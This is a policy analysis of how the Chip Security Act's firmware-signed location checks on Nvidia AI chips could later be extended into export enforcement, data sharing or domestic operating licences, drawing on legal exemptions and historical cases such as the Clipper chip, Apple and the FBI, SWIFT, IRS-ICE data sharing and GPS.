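The Chip Security Act would not split any key among several holders. A later administration would inherit a system in which Nvidia signs the firmware and the Commerce Department decides what exporters must do. It could repurpose that system in four main ways. The table applies if Congress passes something close to the House amendment of June 2026.

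| Route | Legal act needed | Who could see it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover more chips, places or users | A Commerce rule or a notice to one company; probably a statute for chips used in the US | Two committees and the public for a rule; perhaps only the company for a notice | Congress, by passing a law |
| Turn checks into enforcement | A rule or licence condition, plus firmware that Nvidia signs | Nvidia, the licence holder and anyone able to examine the firmware | Nvidia, by refusing to sign; some owners, by refusing the update; Congress |
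| Use location and ownership data for other ends | Possibly only an agreement between agencies | The officials involved | Congress; foreign governments, by restricting the data |
| Single out a firm or country | A licence refusal, or a special requirement for one party | The firm affected, which may not learn the reason | Courts, if the firm has a constitutional claim |

### What export-control law exempts

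The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires US agencies to publish a draft of a new rule and consider the public's comments, and it lets people harmed by a decision ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts almost everything officials do under it from both the comment process and this kind of court review. The June amendment would extend the exemption to the Chip Security Act.

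The exemption also removes two less familiar protections. An agency normally has to warn a licence holder in writing, and give it a chance to comply, before revoking its licence. And if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence normally stays valid until the agency decides. Export licences have neither protection. If Commerce issued operating licences under the 2018 Act, an owner who applied in good time could still lose its licence while the application sat in a queue. (The chip's meter would in any case run down to zero whatever the law provided.)

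According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, a similar clause in the predecessor statute made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". The clause also exempted the department's rules from court review and compulsory public comment.

Some checks remain. One of the two exceptions in the 2018 Act concerns penalties, so a company facing a fine has procedural rights that a company refused a licence lacks. The president must tell the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance about any change to the export regulations and explain why, but this duty does not cover a decision on a single licence. Courts are also reluctant to treat a general exemption as barring constitutional claims, such as a claim that officials punished a company for its speech.

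The June amendment would require the Secretary to consult the public on the first rule and on later mechanisms, mostly "in a manner determined appropriate by the Secretary". The Secretary could claim to have complied after one short meeting, and a company that disagreed would struggle to get a court to hear its complaint.

### More chips, places and users

The June amendment defines the covered chips by their export classification numbers, on a list that Commerce maintains, and adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Commerce could extend the system to more data-centre chips by editing that list. But the US House of Representatives text excludes central processing units and chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so a government that wanted to track gaming GPUs would need some other authority.

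The amendment has no comparable limit on countries. The Secretary could name any country a destination of concern, because the text sets no criteria for doing so. Every exported chip would already need a security mechanism, so adding a country would not bring in more chips, but the mechanism would then have to detect when a chip was moved there.

The government has begun to control who uses chips as well as where they go. Kasanmascheff reports that under the Commerce rule of 19 November 2026, a data-centre operator may need a licence to start using covered chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company based in China. The rule can therefore apply when nobody has exported or moved anything. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would go further and let Commerce require licences for remote access to chips if their use could pose a serious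 risk to national security or foreign policy.

A later administration would find it harder to control chips inside the United States. The amendment's requirements apply to exports and to movements abroad, and under one of its rules of construction, nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply them domestically. A president who wanted to control domestic chips without going to Congress would have to rely on another statute, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden invoked in 2023 to make AI developers report large training runs. Requiring developers to hold a licence to compute goes much further than requiring them to report, so a court might well reject that use of the Act.

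Congress could reverse any of these extensions, but the president could veto its bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. According to Lau and colleagues, the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

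### From a location check to a lock

To turn a location check into a lock, Commerce would first have to require chips to restrict themselves when nobody can verify their location or when their licence runs out. Nvidia would then have to sign firmware that does this. Commerce could set the requirement by rule or, more quietly, write it into one company's export licence without changing any regulation. The licence condition would be enforceable because, under the U.S. Code, breaching a licence also violates the Act.

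An export permission can carry terms unrelated to smuggling. When President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, he announced that 25% would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

The June kill-switch clause is a weaker safeguard than the protection FDD Action described in March. It limits only what the Act may be "construed to direct", so the Act cannot be read as requiring a kill switch, but the clause does not stop a Secretary from choosing to require one under another law.

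It is less clear whether the Secretary could require a kill switch under the Chip Security Act itself. The stronger reading is probably that the Act gives no such power. The listed aims of its later "enhancements" are mostly to detect diversion and improve compliance, and Congress is unlikely to have singled out kill switches only to leave them available. But the enhancements are optional, since the Secretary "may" require those found appropriate, and a lawyer could argue that an optional measure is not one that the Act directs. The required study also covers methods of preventing "unauthorized use", which gives some support to the view that the Secretary has the power.

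A second rule of construction makes it easier for an administration to rely on another law. Under this rule, nothing in the Chip Security Act may be construed to direct the Secretary to limit any other enforcement authority, under the 2018 Act "or any other provision of law". A licence condition based on the 2018 Act would therefore not contradict the Chip Security Act, though a company could still argue that the 2018 Act does not authorise it. To prevent this use of other laws, Congress would have to bar the Secretary from requiring such a mechanism under any law.

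The clause would still make it politically harder to impose a kill switch by regulation. An official would have to explain it in advance to two committees, one of which approved the bill on the understanding that chips would keep working normally.

Chips already in place would be harder to lock. Any enhancements would apply when someone exports a chip or moves it again, so a chip that stayed in the same Malaysian data centre would not need them. Commerce could instead tie firmware updates to approval for future purchases, as Petrie suggests.

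### Who else could read the record

A later administration could repurpose the Commerce Department's record of chip locations and users without changing the chips. An intelligence agency could use it to find the data centres that serve a foreign research group, and a trade negotiator could use it to estimate how much a partner country depends on American chips.

It might not need a new rule either. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, a legal opinion on the predecessor statute, allowed Commerce to give some of the information it collected to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies without first finding that this would serve the national interest. The department read the statute's confidentiality clause as barring disclosure to the public but not to other agencies. The June amendment would apply the 2018 Act's confidentiality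 clause to the chip record, and officials who read that clause the same way could share the record widely within the government.

Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether a later administration had turned the system to another purpose. In a case under the older statute, published by Justia, Commerce refused a request for the names of export-licence holders, partly because the names could reveal competitively significant information. Such a refusal protects companies' business secrets, but it also prevents a journalist who suspects misuse from checking whose data the government holds.

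Foreign governments might be a stronger check than anyone in Washington. Commerce's draft rule would have to explain how the system works in countries whose laws protect privacy or keep data within their borders, and offer flexibility where those laws require it. A country could use such a law to keep detailed usage data from leaving, but Commerce could respond by allowing fewer exports to that country.

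### Singling out a company or country

Selective use would be hard to prove, because each decision can look like an ordinary judgment about risk. The June amendment would let the mechanisms vary "by party" for reasons that include foreign policy objectives. An administration could demand regular on-site audits from one cloud company and accept written statements from its rival. It could also set different requirements for two countries and use the difference in a trade negotiation.

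Congress may soon gain some power over individual licences, but it would not help a company in this position. The AI Overwatch Act, which negotiators have cleared for the same defence bill, would as introduced give Congress 30 days to block certain chip exports by joint resolution. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed a complaint that the act would constrain the president. But the power applies only when Commerce intends to approve a licence, so Congress could not use it to make the department approve one it had refused.

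A 2026 dispute over software rather than chips tested how far the government could go in using a security law against an American AI developer. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. After talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March under two statutes, which let it keep the company's products out of defence work.

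Anthropic argued that the government was unlawfully retaliating against it for its position. The government argued that it was protecting national security, because it could not depend on a model whose maker might restrict what it did. The two courts disagreed:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on one designation. She found it invalid under the statute and also an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account.
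- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which deals with risks in what the government buys. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

The Washington majority did not require hostile intent. It relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, some of which had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, and on a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court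 thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that it leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

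Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling by mid-November. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the designation that the court upheld remains in force, and so does the California injunction against the other designation.

The courts disagree, so the case is not settled proof of abuse. But both sides agree that the government used a supply-chain security law in a dispute over contract terms with a domestic company, and one court has allowed it for now. Like that company, Nvidia can change its product through updates, so an administration that wanted Nvidia to sign new firmware might threaten it with a similar designation if it refused.

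Procurement law gives a government less power over a developer than an operating licence would. Any government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic could go on training models and selling them to other customers, whereas a developer whose chips stopped could do neither. That developer would also have less time to get a court ruling. The two courts ruled on the designations at least 149 and 178 days after the government made them, by which time a 90-day licence would have run out. Courts can give temporary relief sooner, but under the 2018 Act a developer would first have to show that the court could hear its case.

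### A hypothetical path to a refused licence

This invented example begins with a location check to stop smuggling and ends with the government withholding a licence from a US developer that trains its models in Ohio. The technical steps follow Petrie's firmware design, which assumes the chips already have certain security features.

| Step | New hardware? | New signatures? | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|
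| 1. In 2028 Commerce requires a location check on exported chips | No | Nvidia signs any firmware needed | The Chip Security Act and Commerce's first rule |
| 2. Nvidia ships the same firmware to all customers, including those in Ohio | No | The same ones | None, as this is a business decision |
| 3. After a smuggling scandal, Commerce grants export licences only for chips that stop without an operating licence | No, if the design works on existing chips | Nvidia signs new firmware, and someone creates a licence-signing key | Perhaps none, if the 2018 Act allows the condition |
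| 4. The licence check reaches the Ohio chips in a driver update but stays switched off | No | Nvidia signs the update | None |
| 5. A new administration requires US data centres to hold operating licences | No | Nvidia signs an update that switches the check on | A statute, or an emergency power that courts might reject |
| 6. The developer quarrels with the government, which does not renew its licence | No | None, because refusing means not signing | None, though a refusal meant as punishment could be unconstitutional |

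The main legal barrier is at step 5, where a system for exports becomes a system for domestic computing. The main technical barrier is at step 3, because nobody has yet put a government's licence check into an AI chip. Nvidia could stop the sequence at several points, most easily by keeping separate firmware for American customers. The Ohio developer could also refuse the update at step 4 if it knew what the update contained.

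If the developer instead trained its models on its own chips in Malaysia, the government could skip step 5, because those chips would have been exported and the licence condition from step 3 could already apply to them. An American company can therefore be more exposed to American chip controls abroad than at home.

### The function-creep argument

Function creep is the extension of a law or technology beyond its original purpose. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, uses the idea to argue that policymakers should reject such controls before anyone installs them. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

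1. **Governments often extend powers beyond their original purpose.** Vipra's example is facial recognition, which police can adopt to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. One example shows that this can happen, but not how often.
2. **Hardware controls would let a government monitor and shut down computing it disliked.** This is true of operating licences but not of location checks.
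3. **It would be much easier to extend the system than to build one from nothing.** Vipra does not spell this out, but the argument needs it, since otherwise the first system would add little to the danger. It holds when a firmware update is enough and fails when the new use needs new chips.
4. **Some later government would want to extend it.** Vipra worries about a state that favours certain corporations. The Anthropic dispute makes a government willing to use security powers against a domestic developer easier to imagine, whichever court was right.
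5. **Nobody would reliably stop it.** The export-control exemption supports this for licence refusals and special conditions. The premise is weaker for domestic licensing, where the government would probably need Congress.

Vipra adds that the controls might fail at their purpose. China and other countries would have more reason to build their own chips, and people still using American ones would be left with the surveillance and corporate control. If so, even a small risk of abuse would be too much to accept. Supporters would answer that slowing the smuggling of advanced chips for several years is worth a lot, even if China eventually catches up.

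The argument is strongest against operating licences, which satisfy every premise except perhaps the last. The argument against a location check depends mostly on the third premise, that officials could easily turn the check into something stronger.

### Three replies, and where each fails

Good information about where chips are makes officials' existing powers easier to use, because officials who have a list of every customer's chips know exactly whom to threaten. Defenders of location checks can reply that verification alone adds no coercive power, since officials still have to act on what they learn. That is true of the chip, but the check itself can also become a source of pressure, through the Act's penalties or Nvidia's power to withhold partner status.

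Users can also refuse unlawful demands. An owner could decline a suspicious update, and Nvidia has the money and lawyers to fight an order in court. This offers real protection when the government needs someone's cooperation, as it would at most steps of the Ohio example. It does not help when a licence expires, because the government is not demanding anything that the owner could refuse. It also does not help against lawful demands, and export-control law is so broad that many unwelcome demands might be lawful. Owners also cannot refuse what they don't know about, and most of them cannot read Nvidia's firmware.

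The last reply is that states can already surveil and coerce. A large AI data centre is a visible building with an enormous electricity bill, and a government can send the police to close one in its own country. This is persuasive for domestic sites, since a location check in Ohio would tell the US government little that it could not learn from the power company. It is much less persuasive abroad, where American police have no authority and an operating licence would give the US government a power over data centres that it now lacks. The difference in effort also weakens the reply. A government needs warrants, officers and a public explanation to raid a hundred data centres, but with operating licences it could stop them all by leaving their owners off the next list of renewals.

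## What happened when earlier systems were put to new uses?

Vipra supports the function-creep argument with only one example, facial recognition. Six other cases are closer to chip controls because each involves a secret key, a sensitive record, a licensing power or a function that a government could use remotely.

| Case | Original purpose | Who held the key, data or power | What changed | Which check acted, and when |
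|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Private phone calls that police could still decode | Two federal agencies, with half of each key | Nothing, as hardly anyone bought it | Buyers and a researcher, within about a year |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Signatures that keep altered software off iPhones | Apple | The government sought signed software to get into a phone | None reached a final ruling; the FBI found another way in after six weeks |
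| SWIFT, from 2001 | Payment messages between banks | SWIFT, a Belgian company | The US Treasury searched the messages for terrorist financing | An EU-US agreement, in 2010 |
| Tax addresses, 2025 | Collecting taxes | The US tax agency | Immigration officers obtained addresses | A court, 106 days after the disclosure |
| Chip revenue, 2025 | Export licences that protect national security | The Commerce Department | The government asked for a share of sales | None stopped it; the legal form changed after five months |
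| GPS, 2000 | Denying accurate positions to enemies | The US military | The government gave up the function | The president, in 2000 and again in 2007 |

### A phone chip with its key in two halves

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the chip was meant "to improve the security and privacy of telephone communications" while still letting the police listen in when they had legal authority.

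Each chip had its own secret key, much as an H100 has a device identity key. The phone encrypted every call with a fresh session key, then encrypted the session key with the chip's key and sent it in an extra field. Anyone with the chip's key could recover the session key and decode the call. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the government split each chip's key into two 80-bit components and gave one to each of two "escrow agents", so investigators needed both components.

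The Justice Department (1994) announced the escrow agents on 4 February 1994, together with rules for releasing the key components. Official questions and answers, which Godwin (1994) circulated online, named the agents as the Treasury's Automated Systems Division and the Commerce Department's NIST. Both agencies had to release their components, a two-of-two rule that could stop a dishonest employee at one agency. The rule offered little protection against an order from the president, because both agencies answered to him.

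The announcement also came almost ten months after the proposal. According to the Federal Register (1994), 19 industry organisations, 213 individuals and seven federal organisations had complained that the government had not published details of the system. Some complained that they did not know who would hold the keys. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose laws to limit encryption. NIST later wrote, in answers to the Senate, that officials were looking at escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments, in an effort to repair trust in a system they had already launched.

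In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users avoid police monitoring. The receiving chip checked the extra field with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then go through encrypted, and the police could not decode it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the back door, but it did not let strangers use the back door.

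The history of Clipper supports the worry that determined owners will evade an on-chip control while honest owners put up with it. It gives less support to Nvidia's use of Clipper as a warning about hackers.

Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the Center. Nobody had a chance to repurpose the system, so Clipper provides no evidence on whether a later government would have abused the keys. Buyers could also avoid Clipper by choosing another phone, while buyers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives and might face a legal requirement. The two systems are most alike in the choice of keyholders. Foster's plan for operating licences, as reported, does not name the signer either, and the comments on Clipper suggest that people will judge such a system partly by who signs.

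### An order to write and sign software

On 2 December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A judge issued a search warrant for one attacker's iPhone the next day, but the FBI could not get past the passcode. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. Outside engineers might have been able to write a version without the ten-guess limit, but the phone would not have loaded it.

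On 16 February 2016 federal prosecutors asked a court to make Apple help, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym issued the order the same day. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. Weintraub's *Apple Argues It Should Not Be Compelled to Write Software* (2016), a law firm's account, notes that she did so before hearing from Apple and that the order required the company to write new software. The software was to work only on that one phone.

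Three days later, prosecutors filed the Justice Department's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016). Apple (2016) asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the Act gave judges no such power and that forcing a company to write code violated its freedom of speech.

The case ended without settling the legal question, and no appeals court ever ruled on it. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government told the court that it might not need Apple's help, and Pym suspended her order (Next TV's *Court Stays Order Directing Apple to Help FBI*). A week later prosecutors reported that they had the data. *Statement of United States Attorney Eileen M. Decker on Government Request* gives a third party's help in unlocking the phone as the only reason for ending the case. The court then cancelled the order in its *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016).

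For AI chips, the Apple case is the best precedent for pressure on the holder of a firmware-signing key. The government wanted Apple to use its key once, on software the government had specified, and did not ask for the key itself. A later administration could similarly ask Nvidia to sign firmware that recognises one customer's device identities, while leaving the key with Nvidia.

Apple gained time by refusing, and the publicity helped the company. But the case left no ruling that Nvidia could rely on if it refused to sign, or that the government could use to compel it. Nvidia is probably in a weaker position than Apple was, because it depends on the government for export licences.

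The request was also narrow, covering one phone that the FBI lawfully held and had a warrant to search. An order to restrict 10,000 working chips would harm customers who were not under investigation, so a judge might be more reluctant to grant it.

### Bank messages and terrorist financing

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to subpoena its messages for the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT is Belgian, but it kept copies of its messages at a data centre in the United States, so the Treasury could subpoena records of payments between Europeans. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006.

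Europe gained leverage on 1 January 2010, when SWIFT began using a new system that kept much of the European data in Europe (European Commission, 2010). The US Treasury then needed European cooperation to keep receiving that data. The two sides signed an agreement in June, and it took effect on 1 August, nearly nine years after the September 11 attacks.

The agreement gave several outsiders a role in checking the Treasury's access to the data. *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011), from the European digital-rights group EDRi, describes Europol, the EU's police agency, as responsible for checking that each American request complies. Independent overseers, one of whom the European Commission appoints, can block individual searches. According to the European Commission, the teams that carry out regular joint reviews include representatives of two national data-protection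 authorities.

The first review, after six months, concluded that both sides had implemented all the relevant elements. However, it mainly checked whether the mechanisms were in place, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement* (2011). In March 2011, Europol's data-protection supervisors reported that the written requests were too vague to check properly, yet Europol had approved them all. The Commission and the Treasury also take part in the reviews, so they are partly judging their own work.

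The reviews have continued, and the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) is a recent example. According to the European Parliament (2019), they must consider how many messages the Treasury accessed and how often it passed on leads. Similar figures would be useful for a chip record, since a sudden rise in searches could alert an overseer that officials were using the record for something new.

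Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects information about foreign data centres for commercial and compliance reasons, but an American agency might want it for intelligence, as with SWIFT's data. A country such as Malaysia would have less leverage than Europe had. SWIFT was a European company and could move its data to Europe, but US courts can usually order an American company such as Nvidia to produce records that it controls abroad. A host country would do better to settle who may read the data before its cloud companies enrol.

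### Tax addresses and deportation

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the home addresses of most people in the United States because they file tax returns. Congress made those returns confidential in 1976, after the Watergate scandal and White House efforts to harass people on an "enemies list". Edwards (2026) recounts this history in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. One exception lets the IRS give some information to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in a non-tax criminal investigation.

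For years the IRS read this exception as ruling out requests for an address alone, and its manual still called such requests invalid in 2025. Congress had not changed the law when, on 7 April of that year, the IRS signed an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security to supply the addresses of people under criminal investigation for failing to leave the country.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Each request from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had to give the person's name and address, the criminal statute, the reason for the request and the officers involved. The IRS would return any request that did not meet these requirements. The law requires the name and address so that the government can get confidential tax records only for people it has already identified, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

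In practice, ICE sent a single file with about 1.28 million people in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes what the IRS did with it:

1. For most of the people it identified, the IRS matched the name and taxpayer number in ICE's file against its own records.
2. It did not compare the addresses. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code, so an entry reading "Unknown Address" could get through.
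3. It disclosed 47,289 addresses, or 3.7% of those that ICE had asked for. About 90% of these came from matching names and taxpayer numbers.
4. The responses all went to one ICE employee, who could hardly have been personally engaged in 47,000 investigations.

The IRS later estimated that ICE had supplied incomplete or insufficient addresses for less than 5% of these people, which would be fewer than about 2,400. It admitted this only in February 2026, six months after the disclosure, in filings for lawsuits that outside groups had brought. Without the lawsuits, the public might never have found out. (The admission also led members of Congress to ask an inspector general to investigate.)

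Several courts have now ruled, on different questions:

- On 21 November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) held the disclosure of 7 August unlawful. The judge suspended the policy and barred further sharing except in strict compliance with the law.
- On 5 February 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts ordered ICE and its parent department not to look at or use the addresses that they already had.
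- On 24 February the appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement itself. Edwards wrote that the statute clearly allows the IRS to disclose an address in answer to a valid request. The court also treated the agreement as a non-binding statement of policy, which judges could not review under the Administrative Procedure Act.
- On 8 September a panel of the same court upheld the November order. It found that the procedure the IRS actually used "indisputably contravenes" the tax code, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).
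- On 7 October a second appeals court, in Boston, heard the government's challenge to the Massachusetts order. The judges suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's returns, reports Manganis (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. That appeal seems to be still undecided.

The two Washington rulings are consistent. The law permits sharing for criminal investigations, but the IRS broke the law's conditions. If ICE sent real addresses and named the investigators on each case, it could probably obtain addresses lawfully under the same agreement. The courts have therefore made the new use slower and more laborious but have not ruled it out.

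The government disputes even that. It told the district court that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data". In the Boston appeal, it also argues that the challengers have no right to sue (Shaw, 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). The Washington court called the complaint about hindering law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

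The delay harmed the people concerned. The first court order came 106 days after the disclosure, and the order against using the data came 182 days after it. Officers who have seen an address still know it after a judge forbids their agency to use it.

This case is the closest match for the Commerce Department's proposed record of chip locations and users. It shows how officials could reuse such a record without a new law, by reinterpreting an exception and automating the requests. The courts could intervene largely because the 1976 law specifies what a request must contain and who may receive the answer. The Chip Security Act has no comparable list. The plaintiffs also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, but export-control law exempts officials from review under that act. But the chip record would mostly concern companies, which can afford lawyers and are much less vulnerable than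 someone facing deportation.

### A share of chip sales

Export licences exist to keep sensitive goods from people who might use them against the United States. In 2025 the government began using them to raise money as well.

In August, a month after the administration promised to lift its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, the two companies agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China to secure export licences (Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). President Trump confirmed the terms and said he had first wanted 20% (AP (2025), in *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales*).

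Members of both parties objected to the government taking a cut of revenue from chip exports to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, questioned the legal basis and warned against a precedent that gives the government an incentive to approve sales (Export Compliance Daily, *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). His Democratic counterpart, Raja Krishnamoorthi, told Fortune (2025) that controls must not become "creative taxation schemes disguised as national security policy".

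They had a legal point, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control law bars fees for licence applications. The administration could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, but a company that needs a licence has little freedom to refuse.

The government kept the idea of taking a share of chip sales but changed its legal form. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, under a trade law from 1962. A paper from the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the tariff as a way to implement the 25% fee he had already announced. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so a US import tariff would not normally apply to a sale to China. But HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, citing Reuters, reports that chips bound for China must first enter the United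 States for testing. HotHardware expects the tariff to face less legal scrutiny than a direct share of sales.

The day before the tariff, the Commerce Department had also eased its licensing policy for these chips, moving to case-by-case review subject to security requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nvidia welcomed the change and argued that America should want its companies to compete for vetted commercial business (Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026)). The sequence shows the government linking money and security, and no court or vote in Congress stopped it, though this doesn't prove that money changed anyone's judgment about security.

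This is legally the closest of the six cases because it involves the same department, the same main company and the same kind of licence. It did not involve a signing key, but a key for signing operating licences would make the charge easier to repeat. An export licence gives the government one chance to ask for payment before a sale, while a 90-day operating licence would give it about four chances a year for as long as the chip ran. The owner would already have paid for the chip and would lose much more by refusing to pay the charge.

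### A function that the government gave up

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS), and for years it made the civilian signals less accurate so that enemies could not use them to aim weapons. This function, called Selective Availability, could cause position errors of up to 100 metres in civilian receivers in the 1990s.

President Clinton stopped the degradation of civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that civilian users would be able to find their positions up to ten times more accurately. He could end the practice partly because the military had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a particular region instead of degrading them everywhere.

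The military had set the error to zero, but the satellites could still degrade the signal, and a later president could have raised the error again. Civilian users still worried about this. In September 2007 President Bush accepted a recommendation to stop buying satellites with this function, as the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) announced. One reason, according to the Defense Department's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007), was to remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users.

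Inside GNSS reported that the first satellites without Selective Availability would launch from 2013, but the first one went up in December 2018, more than 18 years after Clinton's decision. Older satellites kept working alongside the new ones, so users still had to rely on the government's statement on its official GPS page, *Selective Availability*, that it had "no intent to ever use Selective Availability again".

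A licence check that Nvidia shipped but left switched off would resemble the GPS satellites between 2000 and 2007. A president could promise never to use it, and a successor could ignore the promise. Removing the check from future chips would protect owners better, but only once those chips replaced the old ones. That would take less time than replacing satellites, because AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner. The comparison is weaker on ownership, because the US government owned every GPS satellite and could change them without anyone else's consent. It also didn't need the GPS feature to catch smugglers, so it gave up less by removing it than an export bureau would by removing the licence check.

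### What the six cases support

The attempts to put these systems to new uses relied on existing legal powers. The FBI used an act from 1789, the IRS an exception from 1976, the White House a tariff law from 1962 and the Treasury its power to issue subpoenas. This supports the function-creep argument's premise that extending a system is easier than building one. Supporters of chip controls who expect Congress to block new uses should ask whether an existing law already permits them.

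An effective check also needed someone outside the government who had something to withhold or a right to sue. Phone buyers could ignore Clipper, Apple could refuse to sign, SWIFT could move its data to Europe, and taxpayer groups could go to court. The chip companies wanted their licences and agreed to pay, and critics in Congress could not enforce their objections by themselves. An owner who depends on a renewable licence would be in much the same position as the chip companies.

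Outside checks usually took longer than a 90-day licence would last, as in the Anthropic dispute. The first court order on the tax data came after more than three months, and Europe took most of a decade to get an agreement on SWIFT. Delay helped Apple, because nothing could happen until it signed.

These cases don't show how often such systems are abused, because they were picked for involving a new use that somebody attempted or feared. Many government databases and signing keys have probably served their original purpose for decades without leading to a lawsuit or news coverage. There may also be secret uses that nobody has discovered, so the cases could overstate or understate the problem. To estimate how often governments repurpose such systems, a researcher would have to list comparable systems without knowing what became of them, then count how many were repurposed.

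## Can the hardware be built so that later governments cannot widen its use?

A later president cannot use a function that the hardware lacks, which is why the newer GPS satellites protected civilian users better than a promise did. Designers of AI chips can apply the same idea in several ways. Some would bind a later government, while others would only let the public see what it did. The difficulty with nearly all of them is that Nvidia can change how its chips behave by signing new firmware.

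### Leaving enforcement out

The simplest limit is to build the chip only for verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that such a chip would give governments no new way to restrict anyone directly. The report also proposes keeping enforcement off personal devices entirely.

A chip that only reports can also do without some features that owners might fear. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough for it, since its attestation shows which version it is running. Its enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering. An enforcing chip needs compulsory updates and an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it.

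The drawback of leaving out Petrie's licence check is that a smuggled chip keeps working. The omission is also easy to reverse, because a driver update could add the check to a chip sold purely for reporting.

A separate device that can only monitor the AI chip would partly limit how later governments could widen the system's use. In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, the guarantee processor sits on the only path into the chip, where it can both monitor and block data. A passive device, such as one that measures power use, can only monitor, so a government that controlled its firmware could not use it to stop the chip. But a device off the main data path is easier to spoof, and Nvidia could still add a stop function to the AI chip itself.

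The flexHEG design does restrict one dangerous function, the tamper response, which can wipe the chip's secrets or destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

### What a firmware update can undo

Suppose Nvidia ships firmware with a rule that the chip will never require a licence. A later update could delete the rule, along with any code meant to protect it. Under k-of-n approval, deleting the rule would take several signatures, but the signers could still agree to do it.

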